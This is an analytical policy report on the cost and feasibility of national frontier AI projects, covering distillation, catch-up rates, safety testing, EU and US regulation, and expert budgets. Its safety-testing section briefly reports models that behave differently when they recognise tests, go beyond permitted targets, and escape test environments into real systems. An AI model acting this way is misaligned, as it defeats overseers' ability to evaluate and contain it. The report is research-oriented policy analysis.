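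Larger models learn more from distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, while the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can substitute for a several-fold increase in compute across a broad range of skills, but probably not a tenfold increase. If it substitutes for a fourfold increase, the leaders would still have 2.5 times the effective compute of a developer with a tenth of their chips.

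*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, beats ordinary pre-training only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. If a country wants only one student and would have to train its own teacher to avoid relying on someone else's model, it would do better to train the student directly.

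Reinforcement learning limits the shortcut further. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that at this stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing. A stronger model can suggest problems or mark the answers, but the project still needs its own chips and training system.

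Experts disagree about how much Chinese AI developers owe to distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which also argues for export controls, attributes their progress to it "in significant part". Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation is unlikely to be the main factor and that Chinese engineers are innovative. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150–400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On these numbers, distillation probably helped some companies a good deal without explaining China's progress as a whole.

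A public project could avoid the legal problem by distilling open-weight models whose licences allow it, but it would then learn mainly from models already some months behind the leaders. A student model can surpass its teacher, as Anthropic's mid-sized models once did, but only with good training of its own.

### Papers and hired researchers

Rivals often copy a breakthrough within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know it is worth the effort.

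But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need to train a model with it, and would usually have to run its own experiments first. Epoch AI allows three months for the training, during which the leaders keep working.

Hiring shortens this stage. Toner notes that an important secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change employers. Knowledge of particular methods soon becomes outdated, but judgement about which experiments to run should last longer.

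Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch AI puts junior pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, so a country that trains good researchers on a public cluster may lose them to the companies it wants to catch up with.

### Do followers keep pace anyway?

The best argument against this pessimism is that followers have kept up. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out only ten weeks later. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says Moonshot is competing with the American leaders using far fewer resources and little help from distillation.

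Efficiency may also improve faster for those who follow. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that, after a model first reaches some level of capability, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If that factor is g, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a given model after

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g years

This gives about ten months for g = 16 and seven months for g = 60, in line with the longer measured Chinese lags. The result would be 25 months at the threefold yearly gain Epoch AI uses for pre-training.

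A commenter on the article's LessWrong version objected that the high estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were easy to match with less compute because their methods were inefficient. This is a fair objection to treating the estimate as a general rate of progress. It is still useful for developers who are trying to catch up to know that they can easily match an inefficiently trained leading model with less compute.

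So know-how spreads fast enough to keep a good follower within a year of the leaders, but the follower doesn't draw level because the leaders have moved on by the time it catches up with their old model. The catch-up rate is also based on whichever developer was most efficient at the time, such as DeepSeek, and a new national team is unlikely to be as efficient on its first attempt.

Even the best followers depend on chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. The delay would come from having fewer chips, since its researchers would know as much as before.

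### A moving target

A project that takes two years to match today's best models will finish with a model that meets a two-year-old standard. Suppose a government had set out in December 2024 to match OpenAI's o1, which scores about 143 on Epoch AI's index, and had succeeded this month. After two years of work, its model would score below both the current best model, at 173, and Kimi K2.5, at 148, which has been free to download since January.

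Matching a fixed standard gets cheaper over time. Suppose again that the leaders used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model in early 2026. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a project could match that model in early 2028 with a ninth of the compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the prices in the worked example, the run would cost about $160 million. Matching the scale of the leaders' own runs then, about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the current trend, would cost $35 billion, or 225 times as much, and the project would also need methods as good as the leaders'.

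The leaders' effective compute may be growing even faster. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli estimates that it grows 28-fold a year, combining a factor of 4.5 from compute and 6.3 from better methods. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its computing spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

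The usual measure of lag is also too optimistic for planning. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind, counting from the date when American models had reached its level. But if the Chinese trend continues, Chinese models would not reach the level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its release. This lag is longer because American models have been improving faster. The projection has a wide range, but governments need it to estimate how long they will wait for the capability that others have today.

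If a project starts 30 points behind and the leaders gain 20 points a year, it has to gain 70 points to catch up in two years, or 35 a year. Anthropic has had the fastest trend of the companies scaling01 compared, at 25 points a year. A newcomer may gain points faster than that at first, while it can copy published methods, but it would have to keep up that pace until it reached the leaders.

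## Release records and rules on safety testing

After training a model, a developer still has to find out what harm it could do, build safeguards, meet legal duties and decide who gets access. This took at least a month for the two leading models of 2026 with usable dates. The leaders gain about two points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks, so slow testing puts a national project further behind, though much less than a late data centre does.

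### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer systems or automate AI research. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, European testers start from a specific threat, such as a hacked government database, and measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. They also want several independent checks, not just the developer's own assessment.

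The biology tests need many skilled people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 32 participants had 16 hours to complete one of two research tasks with the model's help. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

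Anthropic decided that the model was below its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed that threshold. A new developer would have to make the same judgement without earlier models of its own to compare with.

Cyber tests quickly become too easy for frontier models. In July the best American models completed about half of the attacks in ExploitBench, and in September OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Leading developers now have to create harder tests, but a developer behind the frontier can still learn something from the old ones, so its testing costs less.

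### Alignment tests and models that recognise them

In alignment tests, researchers look for harmful behaviour that no user asked for. In one test, OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Some safety testing has to come before a developer's staff use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first, before many employees received an early version. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It then collected reports from those employees, ran automated audits of the model's behaviour and studied the model's internal calculations.

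A good result means less if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore looked inside Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised tests without mentioning it, and experimented with suppressing those signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different approach, simulating deployment with requests that OpenAI's staff had sent to its coding tool.

A simple model shows how much work this adds. Suppose that a model does something harmful in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests and always behaves well when it does. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful behaviour at least once, the developer needs about

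n ≈ 3 ÷ (r × (1 − a))

tests. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 tasks, that means 3,000 tests when the model recognises none of them and 30,000 when it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The developer then has to build more realistic tests, and experts have to check whether the model still notices. Buying more chips does little to speed that up.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that over the summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because such incidents had made it less certain. A new developer needs properly isolated networks and staff to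 watch the tests before running similar ones.

### Safeguards, outside testers and stolen weights

If a model has dangerous abilities, the developer can add classifiers, which are smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The developer and outside specialists then try to get past the classifiers. This work can delay the release of a finished model. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

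Classifiers are of little use for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. The developer also can't monitor what downloaders do or withdraw the model later. South Korea's competition and the EU's Grand Challenge both favour open models, which is reasonable given how capable their models are now. If a national project reached the level of Mythos, its government would have to choose between openness and these protections.

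Outside evaluators check the developer's conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute both evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has gone further by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Such specialists are scarce. Chris Canal of the evaluation firm EquiStamp told Axios that colleagues in the British government had left for jobs at OpenAI several times, with two weeks' notice or less.

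The model's parameters, or weights, need protection as well. A thief who copies them gets the model without its classifiers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. This delay is separate from the pause in releases, although some headlines conflated the two. A national project would do better to decide on its security measures before training, since they affect data centre design, staff vetting and the rules on who can copy files.

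### Staged access and government use

Developers increasingly release powerful models in stages. Anthropic, for example, has opened its less restricted Mythos models to more users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A national project could likewise start with a few ministries and companies, which would give the state some use of the model while testers continue to look for problems that would matter once millions of people use it.

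A ministry usually needs a further approval before it can put confidential data into a model. American federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services, and its traditional route often took a year or more. France has a similar qualification called SecNumCloud. These schemes mainly assess the service that hosts a model, so a project can complete much of the approval work before the model exists by renting space from an approved host or seeking approval for its own site.

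### How long recent releases took

Developers rarely publish the date on which training ended. OpenAI published it for GPT-4, and Elon Musk announced the end of Grok 3's pre-training. For more recent models, the table uses the last dated step before release. General release means anyone willing to pay could use the model.

| Model | Last dated step | Limited release | General release | Known interval |
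|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | end of training, August 2022 | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | 6 months to limited, 7 to general release |
| Grok 3 | end of pre-training, January 2025 | none | February 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | internal use of an early version, February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | none | 6 weeks to limited release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | no date cited | June 9, 2026 (Mythos) | June 9, 2026 (Fable) | unknown |
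| Claude Opus 5 | no date cited | none | July 24, 2026 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | pause, about a month before release | September 3, 2026 | some days later | at least a month |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | no date cited | November 9, 2026 (Mythos) | November 9, 2026 (Fable) | unknown |

In *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports the pause for GPT-6 Astra and says the model had triggered OpenAI's safety protocols.

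These intervals measure slightly different things. The times for GPT-4 and Grok 3 include post-training as well as safety work. Anthropic may have continued to train Mythos Preview after February 24, since its staff began with an early version. The interval for GPT-6 Astra starts with a problem that OpenAI found during its checks, so the whole process took longer than the interval.

Anthropic's release dates suggest that testing an upgrade takes less time. It released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months. It can test several models at once, and can rely on its assessment of a stronger model when it assesses a weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is safe partly because it is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

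A newcomer's first frontier-scale model has no such predecessor. Three months seems a sensible allowance between finishing the model and its limited release, about twice the time Anthropic took for Mythos Preview. This is a judgement based on very few cases, and it assumes that testing finds no problem that requires more training.

### The EU's duties above 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus and SK Telecom's A.X models are below this threshold. The model built by the winner of the EU's Grand Challenge could be slightly above it, and the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the worked example would use 100 times as much compute as the threshold.

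A developer above the threshold has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. It can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies, or use other methods. The code's safety and security chapter requires a framework that sets out which risks the developer will test for, which levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible. The developer may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria.

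| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the European Commission | within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it |
| Confirm the safety framework | within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
| Send the full framework to the EU's AI Office | within five business days of confirming it |
| Submit a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | before release |
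| Report a serious incident | within two days if it affects critical infrastructure |
| Review the framework | at least once a year after release |
| Keep safety records | at least ten years |

The first deadline is in the act itself. The others come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

At a steady speed, the 116-day run in the worked example would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after about 28 hours. Its developer would know this in advance, so the duty to notify would begin before the run started. The framework would then be due months before there was a finished model to test.

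All these duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to 2027 and 2028. The duties for general-purpose models did not change, according to Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026). Jordamøn (2026) also found, in *LLMs on Lockdown*, that the EU had kept its scrutiny of the most powerful systems.

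The act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so a well-prepared developer could meet the deadlines without delaying the release. But a new team that has misjudged its tests could have to withdraw its model after ministries have started using it.

A project that adapts someone else's open-weight model usually has fewer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on the duties of a model developer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

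### Government testing in Britain and the United States

Britain has one of the most experienced government testing teams but relies on companies to cooperate. The government had been preparing a law requiring developers to submit large models before release. In May 2026 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that there was "no bill at the moment", according to thesolai (2026), a personal blog.

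OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated unevenly with the AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Yet the institute's tests appear in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra that same month, and in Anthropic's for Mythos 5.2 in November. The institute would probably help a British national model, because the developer would have good reason to cooperate and the testers would be nearby.

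The American system is also voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a secret benchmark for hacking ability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

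The wait may be longer than thirty days. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government's period comes before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, and general release usually follows that stage. The White House completed the framework in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished in September, so a foreign developer could not copy the procedure.

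Testing may become compulsory. The Decoder reported in June that OpenAI wants a law requiring government tests of the most powerful models before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors.

California's safety law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to eTrade for all. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Even MiniMax earns well under that, so a new national developer would probably stay below the threshold for years. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them compliance work.

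### GovAI's study of delayed releases

If European rules held models back, we would expect them to be released later in Europe than in the United States, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases came late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in the UK.

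| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | none |

The 71 days apply to the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index. Developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's API from the same day as Americans.

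The researchers traced 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. (The 68 apparently count the EU and the UK separately.) Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data, and models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

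The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases, but the act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market. Limited-access programmes and the June export order looked like a greater threat to European access than European law.

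John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should account for the risk of such delays. The data protection findings are probably the most useful part for a national project. Unlike an American company, which can postpone its European release and sell elsewhere, a European project can't avoid its home market. It has to settle the legal basis for its training data before pre-training, because removing personal data from a finished model is very difficult.

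The study can't show how long safety testing takes. It measures the gap between a model's American and European releases, and tests that delay both releases equally don't change that gap.

### What testing would cost a new developer

Leading companies don't publish the total cost of their testing, but the main parts can be estimated. Computing is the smallest part. The British institute's simulated network attack uses up to a billion tokens per model, which costs $8,000–40,000 at Fable 5.2's public prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

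A developer that ran a thousand tests of this size would spend $8–40 million at those prices, but far less on its own chips. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the tests would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the run in the worked example. On GB300s at 10% utilisation, they would cost about $1.2 million. Long inputs would raise the cost, but even $12 million would be a small part of a programme that costs billions.

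People cost more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, in addition to the people who already did this work. A new developer willing to copy published methods might manage with 50–150 people. They would cost $12–36 million a year at MiniMax's average pay, or $50–150 million a year at $1 million each.

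Outside specialists would add a few million dollars. For example, 5,000 hours of attacks on the safeguards would cost $1.5 million at $300 an hour. Altogether, the first year of testing would cost roughly $15–200 million, or at most 2% of a $10 billion programme. Hiring 50 people who can do this work well may be a bigger difficulty than the money, because the leading companies want the same people and have just begun seeking more of them.

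Safeguards also cost money for as long as the model is in use. The first classifiers that Anthropic described in detail, in early 2025, increased the computing needed for each request by about 24%, though later versions needed much less. A 24% increase would add nearly 180 chips to the 740 H100s in the earlier example.

### Is testing a main cause of delay?

Safety testing has become a constraint on the leading companies' schedules. Anthropic has the chips for its next pre-training run but will not start before January, and it may wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Amodei has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A 90-day wait and a 30-day government review would together add as much as four months to each generation.

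The Next Web reports that before Trump signed his order, American companies argued that compulsory testing would slow innovation and put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies without the same requirements. That is plausible in a race where rivals are months apart.

Safety testing adds proportionally less time for a country that must first build a data centre. Six weeks of testing is about 6% of the 24 months that a typical 100 MW site takes in the United States, and 3% of the 42 months it takes in Germany. Even three months would be a small part of such a project. If the leading developers slow down for safety while the national project is still waiting for electricity, their delay helps it.

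Testing takes up a larger share of the schedule if a project rents its chips. The run in the worked example lasts just under four months, so three months of testing would nearly double the time from the start of the run to the first users. A project in a hurry would be tempted to save a few weeks by cutting tests, but a serious failure after release could delay it by far more and lose it the trust of the ministries that were supposed to use the model.

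A project that has its next experiments ready can use most of its chips while the testers work. Renting 100,000 GB300s costs about $12.5 million a day at the rate Anthropic pays, or more than $1.1 billion over three months. A project that planned only a single model would have to either pay for idle chips or give them up and hope to rent them again if the tests showed that the model needed more training.

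## Expert budgets and forecasts for a full project

Published budgets for a complete frontier project range from about $37 billion to $500 billion. They use roughly the same price per chip but differ on how many chips the project needs and whether it should try to match the American leaders.

### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht gave the highest figure in June 2026, days after the American directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. His four-year project would belong to a coalition of democracies, starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, though he doubts they would risk their security ties with Washington.

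| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | 3 million Blackwell-class chips (Nvidia's generation before Rubin) |
| Political support | $80 billion | energy subsidies and payments to people and regions that lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | about 3,150 people |
| Existing companies | $25 billion | roughly half of the coalition's AI developers |
| Rented computing | $25 billion | work before the project's own sites open |
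| Grid and power plants | $10 billion | new capacity |
| Electricity | $3 billion | running the sites |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | coding help in the first 18 months |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

Leicht calls the total an informed guess. He isn't an expert on chips or data centres and warns that his numbers for them could be far off, though he trusts the order of magnitude. He also describes the staff costs as speculation.

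Known prices support Leicht's figure for the largest item. South Korea's ministry most recently paid about $81,000 per B200, a Blackwell chip, installed and ready to use. Three million would cost about $240 billion at that price, or about $340 billion at New Carlisle's cost per H100-equivalent. Leicht's figure lies between these two estimates.

The $3 billion electricity budget looks too small. Leicht expects the sites to need 5–6 gigawatts, and at $100 per megawatt-hour, $3 billion would run them for seven or eight months. Four full years would cost about $18–21 billion, which would hardly change the project's total.

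Leicht's staff costs look too high. He allows $2.5 billion for seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff and at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers. Yet he puts senior researchers' pay at $5–8 million a year, which comes to only $3–5 billion over four years. The technical staff would get an average of $3.3 million a year each. At $1 million a year each, they would cost $12 billion. Leicht would pay so much because the project has no valuable shares to offer and must compensate in cash.

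Political support costs more than the staff. Leicht compares this spending to a package of bribes, and says governments are already considering many of the subsidies. He includes it because voters may turn against AI during the four years, and because the United States could tempt individual members to leave. Excluding political support and the purchase of companies such as Mistral and Cohere, the project would cost $381–406 billion.

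Leicht bases his figure of 3 million chips on the computing capacity that one major American developer has already scheduled. His project would serve fewer users than such a company but might do more research. Company accounts provide another check on the total. Developers have spent 7 to 20 times the cost of their final runs, and a run on the scale that leading developers are likely to reach in early 2028 would cost about $35 billion, so the total would be $245–700 billion. The ratio comes from much smaller budgets, so the check is rough, but $500 billion is a believable price for matching the leaders of 2028. The same method gave only $10–28 billion for the run in the worked example.

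### Two years to a frontier model

Leicht expects the project to have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the leaders, within months of the first clusters starting up. He thinks it might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if things go well. xAI, which had one owner who could make every decision, took 28 months to catch up with the leaders, with its Grok 4 model.

The rented computing would not be enough to meet that date. At the rate Anthropic pays, $25 billion rents about 270,000 GB300s for two years. In 8.6 months, the longest run worth doing, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a quarter of what a leading run would use in early 2028 if the current trend continues, and using every chip for the run would leave none for experiments. The project's own sites would therefore have to open well before the two years are up. A typical 100 MW site in the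 United States takes 24 months to build, and Leicht's project needs more than fifty times that capacity.

His plan also needs American cooperation. If Washington tried to block the project's chips, his coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, hoping that Nvidia would lobby for the project to protect its own supplies. Access to coding agents is another problem, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing frontier language models. He told Reed (2026) in a podcast interview that researchers without such agents would be much slower and would fall further behind as the leaders' agents improved.

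In the same interview, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the price. At that rate, it is already close to $600 billion. He thinks the richer democracies could afford the project together, but that no treasury would willingly buy a share of something with no business case and so much exposure to American pressure. He thinks the project probably won't happen.

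### CERN for AI

The smallest full budget comes from *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a European institute modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The institute would cost €31.5 billion ($37 billion) over three years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 200,000 GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
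| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

Each superchip contains two B200s, so the plan has 400,000 chips as Leicht counts them. The hardware and buildings cost about $71,000 per chip, compared with his $92,000–100,000. The plan has about as many staff as Leicht's, but their average pay is €500,000 a year.

This amount of computing was well judged for its time. If the EU had bought the chips in time for 2026, as the plan intended, they would now have about 60% of the capacity of the largest known site and could complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the worked example in about a month. The plan also proposed no more than five campuses, on the grounds that spreading the chips across every member state would make training too inefficient. The gigafactory programme has a similar target sum but divides it among seven sites that will serve many users.

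Juijn and colleagues proposed that the institute divide its computing power among three to ten research programmes on trustworthy AI, such as systems that combine neural networks with formal logic and designs that researchers can mathematically prove safe. They did not aim to beat American companies at their own methods, arguing that those companies have years of confidential know-how and would keep their lead in infrastructure. The institute could still train large general-purpose models, partly for the experience, and could rent out its chips if everything else failed.

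Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warned that catching up would become more expensive the longer the EU waited. *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from their think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, nevertheless kept the estimate at €30–35 billion. It came out a week after OpenAI and its partners announced $100 billion of American data centres. That sum would now pay for an ambitious research institute, but it would no longer be enough to put the EU among the leaders.

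### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about reaching the frontier. They want mid-sized powers to pool computing, researchers and data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

The economic argument for pooling is strong. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short article based on the memo, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries that share one model pay for training once instead of ten times. Each can then buy inference chips for its own population.

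Abecassis and colleagues give no total budget. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. If a programme costs 7 to 20 times as much as its final training run, one with a leading run in 2028 would cost $46–130 billion, far below Leicht's estimate.

These projections already look too low. The memo projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026, but New Carlisle cost $35 billion. Excluding buildings and power equipment, its cost was still about five times the projection. For training runs, the memo used the older growth rate of 2.4 times a year. At Epoch AI's current rate of 3.5, the leading run in 2028 would cost about $21 billion instead of $6.6 billion. The memo acknowledged that its method had significant limitations and cited Amodei's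 much higher expectation of $5–10 billion per run by 2026.

They also counted on five European gigafactories by 2027, but the first are now unlikely to open before autumn 2028. Their evidence on talent is also weak. They found that 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That includes anyone born in Canada or France who has spent a career in California. Citation counts also favour older academics over the engineers who trained the latest models. The finding shows that many leading researchers have ties to these countries, but not that they would leave their jobs to return.

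The memo's best argument is that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave behind trained staff, datasets, infrastructure and governments that understand the technology. Leicht rejects this reasoning because he thinks a project that misses the frontier becomes a subsidised follower and doesn't solve the problem that justified it. Both views can be right, because a data centre keeps some value after a failed project but doesn't replace a model that Washington has withdrawn.

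### Starting small

A government could also begin with a narrow goal and fund the next stage only if the last one worked. Most of the late starters in the company records grew this way. A project that starts with one specialised model or one new training method needs few chips, so American export rules matter less at first. It can also build a team before it receives billions in funding.

The International Center for Future Generations saw an opportunity for such projects in early 2025. DeepSeek had just shown how much a relatively poor company could do, and reinforcement learning was new enough that everyone was still experimenting. The think tank concluded that the richest developer would not automatically win.

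The scenario *Europe 2031* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. It argues that efficient methods and large amounts of computing reinforce each other, since more chips make it easier to find further efficiency gains. Leicht adds that if a radically better approach exists, a developer with many chips and researchers will probably find it first. The experiments on model design partly support both arguments, because some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in large models.

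Starting small therefore makes most sense as a way to learn before committing more money. If a country spends a few hundred million dollars and learns that it can't recruit a good team, it has avoided a much larger loss. But the leading developers keep advancing in the meantime, and a specialised model is not a small version of a frontier model. The later stages still require the computing power that the early ones didn't need.

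### A fallback below the frontier

The blog post *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a national model that doesn't try to match the leaders. Its author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The post proposes national laboratories, backed by the state and large domestic companies, that would improve on the best open-weight models. Access to American models would stay the priority, and the national model would be an "always-on fallback".

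The paper argues against relying on either American or open-weight models. American companies increasingly choose who may use their strongest models, and the US government can use that access as leverage. Open-weight models are less capable, their developers may stop publishing them, and a defence ministry can't safely rely on Chinese ones because they may contain backdoors. A decent national model would also help a country negotiate with foreign suppliers, because it wouldn't have to accept whatever price they set.

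The historical example is POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker that the World Bank advised against building in 1969 because Korea had no iron ore, little capital and a small market. By 1981 the Bank called it the world's most efficient steel producer. But Japanese steelmakers had helped POSCO build its first mill, and steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up over a decade. AI leaders have little reason to help a rival, and their models are obsolete within a year.

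The post gives no price for a fallback. MiniMax and Zhipu each spent about $300 million on R&D in the first half of 2026 and are months behind the leaders. At that rate, a fallback would cost about $2.5 billion over four years, or roughly 0.5% of Leicht's budget. It would probably cost several times more, because MiniMax's spending has more than doubled in a year and a new laboratory would be less efficient.

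Leicht objects to fast followers on the grounds that a second-rate model is no substitute if the United States restricts access to frontier models, and that a country can import the better model if it doesn't. The June interruption fits neither case, because access came back after 18 days. If a future order covered older American models too, even a mediocre fallback would be useful during a short interruption.

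His objection is much stronger for cyber defence and other contests in which small differences decide who wins, because a fallback that is half a year behind is least useful there. *Against Comparative Advantage* uses these areas to show why countries need the frontier.

### Giving up the attempt

*The Window Has Closed* (Curran, 2026) argues that countries had from February 2023 to February 2026 to reach the frontier and missed their chance. Curran thinks leading models now help build their successors, so anyone without such a model falls further behind with each generation. He cites a 2023 investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. He also expects the United States to treat advanced chips like uranium, with licences, tracking and limits even for allies.

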